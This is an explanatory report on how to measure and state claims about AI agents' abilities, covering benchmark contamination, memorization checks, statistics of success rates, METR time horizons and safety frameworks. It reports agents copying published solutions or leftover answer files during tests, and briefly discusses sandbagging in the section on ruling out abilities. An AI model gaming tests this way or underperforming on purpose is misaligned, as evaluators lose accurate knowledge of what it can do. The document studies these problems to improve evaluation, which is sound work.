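An agent can also solve a task because the answer was in its model's training data, or because the agent found the answer during the attempt. Suppose the invented agent's 4-hour task comes from a public benchmark, and its solution has been on the web for years. Some of the agent's 6 successes in 10 attempts may then be due to memorization. The firm that hopes to rely on the agent needs to know how many, because its own repairs won't have published solutions.

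### What the agent may have seen

In the simplest case of contamination, the training data contain both the task and its answer. The model may then succeed purely from memory, and such a success is no evidence that it can do another task of the same length. It isn't evidence of inability either, because the model might have solved the task without having seen the answer.

Close copies and discussions are harder to detect. A forum post may explain the decisive step of a proof without quoting the problem, and a program's release notes may name the function that a hidden test checks for. A model exposed to such text may still have to do most of the work. Its success shows that it can finish the task with a hint, which is a narrower skill than finding the solution without one.

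Agents also find answers during the attempt, on the web or in files the testers forgot to remove. NIST treats this separately from contaminated training data because it can happen even when the task is newer than the model. An agent that finds the answer this way has shown that it can search, which is a general skill but seldom the one the claim is about.

Finally, a developer can train a model on thousands of tasks designed like those in the test, without using the test's own tasks. The model then has a real skill that works on new tasks of that design, but the skill may be narrow. Kwa, writing for METR, thinks a benchmark overstates performance on real work unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

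### Comparing old tasks with new ones

The easiest check is to compare the model's performance on tasks published before and after its training cut-off, which is the date of the newest material in its training data. If the model does much better on the older tasks than on similar newer ones, some of the older tasks were probably in its training data.

Claude Mythos Preview's result on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad passes this check. The competition took place on 21 and 22 March, after the model's cut-off, and the model had no tools, so it couldn't look anything up. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model, it scored 97.6% over ten attempts at each of the six problems, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Memory of these problems can't explain the result, though new olympiad problems often call for familiar techniques. The score is good evidence of skill at olympiad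 proofs and weaker evidence about other mathematics.

Comparing tasks by date doesn't work if the newer tasks are harder, or if the developer added more recent material in a later round of training. Evaluators can instead write new equivalents of the old tasks. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic problems modelled on the public benchmark GSM8k and written by people without help from AI (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*).

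The worst-affected models were 8% less accurate on the new problems. Most versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause. The relation was loose (r² = 0.36), so it probably wasn't the only cause.

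Even a contaminated model may have much of the ability its score suggests. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6% lower on new problems but still solved over half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of contamination. Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developer protected only that model's training data from contamination. They think a strong enough model learns to solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones.

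### Changing the question

Altering an existing task takes less work than writing a new one. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its staff searched the training data for CharXiv questions with distinctive answers and found most of them there, with their answers. They then altered 100 items to change the right answer. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might ask about the second-lowest instead.

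A model that had only memorised the answers would have done worse on the changed items, but Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better. This agrees with the GSM1k result for leading models and shows that a benchmark can be in the training data without much effect on the score. There could still be a small effect. The higher scores suggest that the changed items were slightly easier, which could hide some benefit from memory. A model that knew a chart from training could also use that knowledge to answer either the original or the changed question.

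The method works only for tasks that someone can change without making them easier or harder. Anthropic found too few of these in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark based on sources such as university exams and textbooks, and left the benchmark's results out of the system card. Long software tasks have the same problem. If someone only renames a variable, a model that remembers the solution can still use it, but changing the bug creates a new task of unknown difficulty.

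A program can generate new versions of some puzzles. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of generated problem, from sums to sudoku, and used exact calculation or solving programs to establish the right answers. According to the paper, each kind has more than 10^15 possible problems. Even if a model had trained on 10^12 problems of one kind, the chance that a random new one was among them would be at most 1 in 1,000. This argument is weaker for two of the puzzles, for which the paper elsewhere gives a figure of only 10^12 possible problems.

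Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, scored 56% on the hardest group. A model that solves one of these problems is very unlikely to have memorized it, but may have learned the method from similar ones. The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, has a well-known solution procedure. The generator is also public, so a developer could train a model on any number of the puzzles. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably count learning a general method as genuine learning, but success then shows skill at these kinds of puzzle, which may not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

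### Asking for the answer

Evaluators can also ask a model to reproduce a task or its solution from memory. OpenAI did this in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

The tasks were nearly impossible because of their tests. OpenAI had examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 82 (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, and others checked for features the description never mentioned.

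A model that has seen the original repair can supply a detail missing from the task description. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the original repair and had 15 turns to draw out details it hadn't already mentioned. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked the worst cases for hints from GPT-5. All three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a task's ID alone.

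An exact copy of an arbitrary detail is strong evidence that the model has seen the text. Failure to produce one is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a different prompt might have worked, or the model might remember only the idea behind the repair. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the audit doesn't show how much of any model's score is due to memory. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI picked because a strong model often failed them. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%.

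OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", after an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of its tasks had errors. Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% is another reason to doubt the benchmark, because the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed tasks on average, by guessing the missing details, remembering them or working around the flaws in some other way.

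### Reading the logs

Logs of an agent's attempts can show whether it looked up the answer. NIST staff had several AI models read each log alongside the known solution and rate their confidence that something was wrong. People then confirmed the cases where cheating had succeeded.

The reviewers found few cases of copied answers. On 40 exercises from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, NIST counted three successes by GPT-5 and one by o3 that relied on solutions published online. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 twice copied the fix from a newer version of the program. Agents also found a Cybench answer in a settings file that the testers had left readable. These counts are minimums, because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

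Exposure is much more common on exam questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web at length before answering, on six sets of medical questions. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it opened a page that gave the answer about a quarter of the time.

The agent usually answered correctly after finding a page that contained the answer. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, its provisional answer was right in 8% of cases just before it found the answer and in 90% just after. The 8% figure is low partly because the researchers counted having no answer yet as wrong. Pages that contained only the question gave no consistent benefit. Logs therefore have to record what was on each page, as well as which sites the agent visited.

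How much finding answers online raises an agent's score depends on what the agent could do without searching. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 licensing questions, but it scored only slightly higher with search (99%) than without (97%). On a harder set of medical questions, Tongyi scored 41% overall and 74% on the 23 questions whose answers it had found.

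The largest score inflation Wang and colleagues report is 4 percentage points, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Tongyi answered 24.8% of 149 questions correctly, but only 20.8% of those for which its searches turned up no sign of the benchmark. They found the full answer to three questions. Excluding those three lowers its score to 23.3%, so direct answers account for about 1.5 points of the gap. The rest may be because the two groups of questions differed in difficulty.

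Blocking access to the answers is better than sorting out the results afterwards. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI disconnects agents from the internet and deletes each project's history after the bug report, because it contains the fix. If a task requires search, testers can block known sources of answers. Anthropic does this for Humanity's Last Exam, and marks an answer wrong if it confirms from the logs that the model took the answer from a source about the exam.

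A list of blocked sites can't cover every source of answers. Valyu Deep Research came across no answers to the 100 licensing questions, perhaps because it searches specialist sources rather than the open web. But one of those sources seems to be PubMed, a database of medical papers, and when the questions were written from PubMed articles, it came across the answer 78% of the time.

### Keeping the tasks private

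Models can't memorise or look up a task that nobody outside the testing team has seen. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k for this reason, and promised to release it by June 2025. But testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. The researchers believed that companies don't usually train on such material, but kept some problems back in case this was wrong.

Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding broken tasks. As a compromise, NIST suggests that developers give out solutions only on request. A private test also doesn't protect against training on tasks of the same design if the developer knows the design.

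### Why the hardest task is most at risk

Memorizing the answer to one task in a benchmark of 500 adds at most 0.2 percentage points to a model's average, but that task may be the hardest one the model solves. Epoch AI notes that the people who rated SWE-bench Verified expected about 90% of its repairs to take an experienced engineer less than an hour. The raters expected only three to take more than 4 hours. If a model has memorized the repair for one of those three, its developer can truthfully report that it solved a task rated at over 4 hours, even if it fails every other task rated at over an hour.

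Hard problems also attract more discussion than routine repairs. Lectures, summaries and simplified proofs soon follow the solution of a famous conjecture. An open problem avoids this source of contamination only until someone solves it. Several of the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test now have solutions, which could be in the training data of later models.

Anthropic's check of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that memorisation may matter more on difficult tasks. An auditing model compared every repair with the original and estimated the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised it. Signs of memorisation included identical code where other solutions would have worked, and the same distinctive comments. The auditor ignored similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks.

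At Anthropic's reference setting, this check removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks, and Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memory doesn't explain the improvement. This is convincing for the average score. The auditor would miss a remembered idea that the model expressed in different code, but Anthropic also saw gains on private tasks.

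The check gives less support to a claim about the hardest task. When Anthropic put the suspicious tasks back, the older models' success rates fell, while Claude Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic says this is consistent with the new model having memorised some of the harder tasks. Anyone who names the hardest task a model has solved should therefore check that task individually, by reading the logs and testing the model on a new, equivalent task.

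### Learning or remembering

A model's success should not be discounted because it learned methods or general knowledge from related material. People learn from solved problems too, and an engineer who has read about a hundred similar faults is experienced. A model that learned a technique from textbooks and can apply it to a new problem has the skill, however much it read.

We wouldn't judge an engineer by a repair whose solution they had just read, and the same goes for a model. A fresh task tests whether either can solve the next problem, which is what matters. Looking up an answer is legitimate if users could do the same. If most of a firm's faults have published solutions, the firm should let the agent search for them and count those successes. But a fault in the firm's private code has no later version to copy the fix from.

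### Whether the fresh tasks are harder

A model may also score lower on fresh tasks because they are harder than the old ones. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers, then gave both to people. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five and succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

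GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8k, scored about the same on GSM8k and the fresh tasks. An older model can't have memorised tasks that didn't yet exist, so if its score also drops on the fresh tasks, they are probably harder for AI. This check is a useful addition to the test on people, because tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. But the comparison is uninformative if the older model fails nearly all the tasks in both sets.

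Suppose the firm writes a fresh equivalent of the 4-hour task, and the agent solves it in 4 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 on the original. Engineers take about 4 hours on either version. An older model, whose training ended before the original appeared, solves each version in 2 of 10 attempts. Greater difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain the agent's drop, though with so few attempts the drop could still be due to chance.

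If the firm uses the fresh result, the agent's successes with the first scaffold are 10, 9, 4, 3 and 0. The hardest task it solves at least half the time changes from the 4-hour task to the 1-hour one. The 50% horizon on METR's curve falls much less, from 5.8 to 4.5 hours, because the curve uses the results on all five tasks. The average success rate falls only from 56% to 52%.

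## Running enough tasks and attempts

The invented agent's drop from 6 successes to 4 on the fresh version of the 4-hour task could be due to chance, and so could its improvement from 3 to 5 on the 16-hour task with the second scaffold. Even if its true success rate had stayed the same, two sets of ten attempts would differ by two or more successes about half the time.

An agent can score well by luck, either because its attempts happened to succeed or because the evaluator happened to choose tasks that suit it. Running more attempts at the same tasks reduces the first kind of luck but not the second.

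### What ten attempts can show

A 95% confidence interval is a range of success rates calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. For small numbers of attempts, the Wilson interval works well. If a share f of n attempts succeeded, the interval contains every rate p for which

(f − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

The term p(1 − p)/n is the variance of the observed share when the true rate is p, so the interval contains every rate within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed share. A common shortcut uses f instead of p on the right-hand side, but for a task with no successes it gives a rate of zero with no uncertainty, which is clearly wrong after only ten attempts.

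| Task | Successes in ten attempts | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 1 hour | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 4 hours, original | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 4 hours, fresh version | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| 16 hours, first scaffold | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 16 hours, second scaffold | 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 40 hours | 0 | 0% to 28% |

If the required success rate is 50%, the agent's rate is clearly above it on the two shortest tasks and clearly below it on the 40-hour task. The hardest task the agent can solve could be the 1-hour, the 4-hour or the 16-hour one. If the required rate is 80%, the results can't confirm that the agent meets it even on the 15-minute task.

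The same intervals apply to real agents. Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. With only 10 attempts each, these results show that both versions can complete the attack, but not that the newer one is more reliable.

To find out whether two success rates, p₁ and p₂, really differ, the number of attempts needed for each is roughly

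n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true rates on the 16-hour task are 30% and 50%, the firm needs about 90 attempts with each scaffold. At $40 an attempt, those 180 attempts cost $7,200. If the true rates on the two versions of the 4-hour task are 60% and 40%, the firm needs about 94 attempts at each version. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed.

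### More attempts or more tasks

Ninety attempts with each scaffold would show which one is better for that particular 16-hour task. The firm probably wants to know about 16-hour tasks in general, and for that it needs more tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at each of T tasks, the variance of its average success rate is

B/T + A/(nT)

B is the variance in true success rate across tasks, and A is the average variance across attempts at the same task. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but B/T stays the same.

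For GPT-5, B was large. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a mixed task, and that an evaluator can run 84 attempts in total. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, depends on how the evaluator divides those attempts among tasks.

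| Number of tasks | Attempts at each task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 11.4 percentage points |
| 28 | 3 | 8.3 percentage points |
| 84 | 1 | 5.5 percentage points |

The first row is close to METR's situation. METR makes six attempts at each task, and its original suite had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Even with unlimited attempts at those 14 tasks, the standard error would be 10.9 points. An evaluator who treated the 84 attempts as independent results would report a standard error of 5.5 points, about half the real one.

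Evaluators repeat attempts anyway because new long tasks are expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, if it could find programmers willing to take several weeks off their jobs. Repeated attempts are also the only way to measure an agent's reliability on a particular task.

### How many passes a benchmark needs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, so an agent's score varied between passes only because of chance in its attempts. The standard deviation of an agent's score across passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. They used this variation to calculate how many passes each of two agents needs for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between them.

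| True difference | Passes per agent at the median variation | Passes per agent at the highest variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 36 | 51 |
| 2 percentage points | 9 | 13 |
| 5 percentage points | 2 | 3 |
| 10 percentage points | 1 | 1 |

Papers often claim improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single pass, which could easily be luck. Nine passes would usually be enough to tell whether a 2-point difference is real, but they require 4,500 attempts per agent.

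Even then, the result applies only to those 500 tasks. One of the agents averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar software repairs, the total standard error for one pass is √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. Variation between attempts contributes 1.5 points and the choice of tasks another 1.5, combined by adding their squares and taking the square root. Averaging ten passes would reduce the total only to about 1.6 points. The real error is probably larger, because the tasks come from just twelve projects and repairs within a project tend to be alike.

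### METR's bootstrap

METR's confidence intervals cover both kinds of luck. They come from a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. The roughly 230 tasks in METR's enlarged suite belong to about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 similar tasks. For each model, a program does the following:

1. It draws 80 families at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families therefore appear several times, while about 37% don't appear at all.
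2. For each family drawn, it draws as many tasks as the family contains, again putting each one back.
3. For each task drawn, it samples the model's attempts at that task in the same way.
4. It fits the curve of success against human time to this new set of results and records the time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the resulting horizons.

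The program starts with families because a model that fails one task often fails similar ones for the same reason. Twenty variations on one problem are much weaker evidence than twenty unrelated problems, so drawing the tasks individually would make the interval too narrow. METR also weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than 16 times.

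The interval shows how much the horizon might change if METR replaced all its tasks with new ones of the same kind. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) points out that the interval overstates the variation between two tests on the same tasks. In other ways it is too narrow. It treats the human times as exact, and ErnestScribbler found that intervals widen by 14% when the analysis allows for uncertainty in those times. The bootstrap also can't draw a task longer than any in the suite.

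### Comparing two models

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's test can't separate models that obviously differ. For example, the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly more capable. A METR researcher replied in the comments that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and that differences between models are generally significant.

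The reply makes sense because every model attempts the same tasks, so a suite that happens to be easy raises all the horizons together. Suppose agent A solves 8 of 20 tasks, and agent B solves the same 8 and 6 more. Their separate intervals overlap, at 22% to 61% for A and 48% to 85% for B. But the agents differ on only six tasks, and B solved all of them. If the agents were equally good, all six differences would favor the same agent only 3% of the time.

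METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so readers can't use the published intervals to compare two models' horizons. To compare them, an evaluator should draw the same tasks for both models in each round and record the ratio of their horizons. But Kwa, writing for METR, describes the error in comparisons as only a bit smaller than the error in individual estimates, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

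### Where METR runs out of tasks

METR can put an upper limit on a model's time horizon only if it has tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why the interval around its estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

Most of the suite's tasks can't help us estimate the task length at which success falls to half. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded in 98% of attempts at the 82 tasks of up to 4 minutes, and in 94% of attempts at tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. Given the second figure, the first adds almost nothing to the estimate.

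The short tasks can still distort the estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that when METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there count heavily against a steep curve. The fitted curve is therefore flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length.

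A mistake in the fitting procedure had made this worse. The procedure should choose the horizon h and the slope β that make the model's results most probable. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which favoured flat curves. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Becker's figure of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 probably dates from before the correction. Anyone who quotes a METR horizon should check that it was calculated after the correction.

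METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same attempts.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, corrected | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

To adjust for errors in the human times, METR added more random error to them, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. METR has little confidence in the exact result. In one set of simulations, the added error sometimes made no difference and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

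A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon substantially. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, changed most models' horizons by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, mainly because it had done very well on a few public machine-learning research tasks. It always succeeded on one that Claude Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization.

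All these estimates lie within the published interval, though the lowest is only just inside it. Most of the alternatives METR tried also lowered the horizons of recent models. The 12-hour figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for tasks of this kind, even though the interval extends much further above it than below.

Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the longest task in that suite is still 30 hours, and METR doesn't trust measurements above 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with time horizons, especially as suites add longer tasks, so readers can see how well the data support each estimate.

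### How many failures support "cannot"

The invented agent failed all ten attempts at the 40-hour task. If its true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and 100 failures with up to 3%. (The upper limit of 28% in the earlier table differs slightly because the Wilson interval has to allow for error in both directions.)

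Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. If its success rate is 5%, all ten attempts will fail 60% of the time, but 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If the task is to break into a network and failed attempts have no consequences, an attacker who tries 100 times would almost certainly get in, even with an agent that the tester had reported as incapable.

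It isn't enough for the tester to make as many attempts as the attacker. After 100 failures the true rate could still be 3%, and at that rate another 100 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. Suppose the tester wants to show, with 95% confidence, that an attacker with K attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding. The number of failures needed is

n = K × ln 0.05 / ln 0.9

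or about 28 for each attempt the attacker gets. Against an attacker with 100 attempts, the tester needs about 2,800 failures and no successes. At the invented agent's cost of $40 an attempt, this comes to over $110,000 for one task.

Few testers have the resources to do that, so they also need evidence from the failures, such as how many steps of a simulated attack the agent completed. An agent that never gets beyond the first few steps is probably much further from success than one that often reaches the last step, even if both have failed every attempt.

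Failures on many tasks don't rule out success on any particular one. Epoch AI made 172 further attempts with GPT-6 Astra on 56 open Erdős problems and got no solutions. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate is unlikely to be above about 2%. But each problem got only about three attempts, and three failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. Conversely, 100 failures at a single 40-hour task are strong evidence about that task but very weak evidence about other 40-hour tasks.

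The calculation also assumes that the attempts fail independently. If the task is broken, 100 failures are no more informative than one, so the tester should first confirm that a known solution passes.

Even a long run of failures puts an upper limit on the success rate only for the token budget and scaffold tested. Claude Mythos Preview would probably have failed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack 100 times in a row with a limit of 20 million tokens, yet it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million. A tester trying to rule out an ability should spend on elicitation and larger token budgets before paying for hundreds of repeats.

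## Writing the claim and checking someone else's

The developer of the hypothetical agent could announce that it solves 40-hour tasks, because the grader accepted one of its ten attempts at such a task. Each row of the table below changes one thing about that claim and keeps the earlier changes.

| Change to the claim | Hardest task solved |
|---|---|
| None (one accepted attempt is enough) | 40 hours |
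| The copied answer counts as a failure | 16 hours |
| The agent must succeed in at least half its attempts | 4 hours |
| A fresh version replaces the 4-hour task, whose solution was public | 1 hour |
| The second scaffold replaces the first | 16 hours |

The last result is the least certain. The agent just reached the required 50%, solving the 16-hour task in 5 of 10 attempts, and nobody has checked whether that task has a published solution. Nobody has run the fresh 4-hour task with the second scaffold. If the agent again solved it in only 4 of 10 attempts, it would meet the required rate on the 16-hour task but not on the 4-hour one, which would show that one task of each length is too few.

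### The parts of a complete claim

A claim is complete if a reader could repeat the test and can tell how far to trust the result.

| Part of the claim | For the invented agent |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | Version 2, tested in November 2026 |
| Kind of task and difficulty scale | Software tasks, ranked by how long they take contractors |
| Rule for success | All hidden tests pass, and copied answers count as failures |
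| Required success rate | 50% |
| Attempts the user gets, and who chooses among them | One, so nobody has to choose |
| Budget per attempt | $50 |
| Scaffold and safeguards | First scaffold, with the safeguards that customers get |
| Contamination checks | A fresh 4-hour task and a review of the 40-hour success |
| Tasks and attempts in the test | Five tasks, ten attempts at each |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for each task |

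The table has two entries for attempts because the user gets one attempt at a task, while the tester made ten to estimate how often a single attempt will succeed. A claim that mentions only "ten attempts" could mean either that the agent had ten chances to succeed or that the tester used ten attempts to estimate its success rate on one.

An honest report on the agent could fit all this into three sentences:

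> In November 2026, version 2 of the model ran in scaffold A with its normal safeguards and at most $50 per attempt. It passed all hidden tests in 9 of 10 attempts at a software task that takes contractors 1 hour (95% interval 60% to 98%) and in 4 of 10 at a newly written 4-hour task (17% to 69%). It passed a 16-hour task in 3 of 10 attempts with scaffold A and 5 of 10 with scaffold B, a difference that could be chance. Nobody had checked whether solutions to the 16-hour task were already published. There was only one task of each length, so these rates may not hold for other tasks that take as long.

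The developer could add that the longest task the agent solved at least half the time with scaffold A was a 1-hour task. The failed 40-hour task belongs in a fuller table, with a note about the copied answer.

A benchmark with many tasks allows a better estimate of uncertainty. NIST's statistical guidance, AI 800-3, proposes generalised linear mixed models, which estimate both each AI model's performance and how much difficulty varies between tasks. NIST tried this method on results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and concluded that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

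### Settings for each use

The right entries depend on which of the four uses the claim is for.

| Setting | Showing that something is possible | Deciding whether to rely on an agent | Ruling out an ability | Tracking progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | One verified success | At least the user's break-even rate | Below the lowest rate that would be dangerous | 50%, the same every year |
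| Attempts | Any number, if the claim states it | As many as the user will make, usually one | Many more than an attacker would get | The same for every model |
| Choice among results | The tester's grader | The user's own check | Any success counts | The same grader every year |
| Budget | Any amount, if the claim states it | What the user will pay | At least what an attacker could pay | Fixed, with a curve for other budgets |
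| Scaffold | The best available | The user's own | The best for this model, with further training if an attacker could do it | One or more shared scaffolds |
| Safeguards | On or off, if the claim states which | On | Off | The same for every model |
| Main thing to check | Copied or remembered answers | Whether the tasks resemble the user's work | Broken tasks and weak elicitation | Whether newer tasks are harder |

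A claim that a model can solve a task may rest on many attempts, because failures don't invalidate a genuine success, but the reader should still know the number of attempts. One success in 3 attempts and one in 3,000 both prove the claim, but the second may take a thousand times as many attempts to repeat.

A reliability claim has to give the success rate for the number of attempts the user will make. The invented agent's pass@5 on the 16-hour task doesn't help a firm that will make only one attempt or can't recognise a correct result.

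A claim that a model can't do a task covers every prompt, scaffold and budget someone might use, and no tester can try them all. Testers therefore use the combination most likely to succeed, because if that one fails, weaker ones probably would too. They also have to consider sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, suggests that testers either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model would otherwise have scored.

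Often testers have neither seen a model succeed at a task nor tried hard enough to rule out that it can. A safety policy therefore needs a rule for what the developer does while the answer is unknown.

### What the safety frameworks specify

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

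This definition covers the tools, the human help and the kind of target, but it doesn't specify a success rate, number of attempts or budget. Those settings could decide whether a model counts as able to attack "many" systems. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 2% of its attempts at each of 50 systems. On average, it would break into one system if it had one attempt at each, and about 43 if it had 100 independent attempts at each.

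OpenAI measures other dangers differently. To meet one test for Critical self-improvement, a model must produce an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns how much the model helps a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. The model's own success rate isn't enough to judge this, because it doesn't show what novices could have done without the model.

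OpenAI is more specific about elicitation. Its tests should use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), the tests should also include further training. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability.

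OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. If the model scores below them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has reached neither. But a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do, so it can't support that conclusion unless the thresholds are low enough to allow for the higher scores that better scaffolds and larger budgets could produce.

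Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a chapter on risk reports and their external review. Anyone checking a claim under this policy should look in those reports for each test's success rate, number of attempts and budget. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request an external review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy was built around capability levels and the safeguards required for each.

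A later version, since replaced, allowed Anthropic to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. To check a claim that a model met this condition, a reader needs to know what scale Anthropic used to measure the distance and how large a gap it considered sufficient. A gap in average score may not reflect the gap on the hardest tasks.

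Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also defines capability levels that call for extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) runs early-warning evaluations, assesses the model's abilities more broadly, and then explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the "tracked" levels added in April 2026 but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. An outsider can check that judgement only if the company publishes its test settings.

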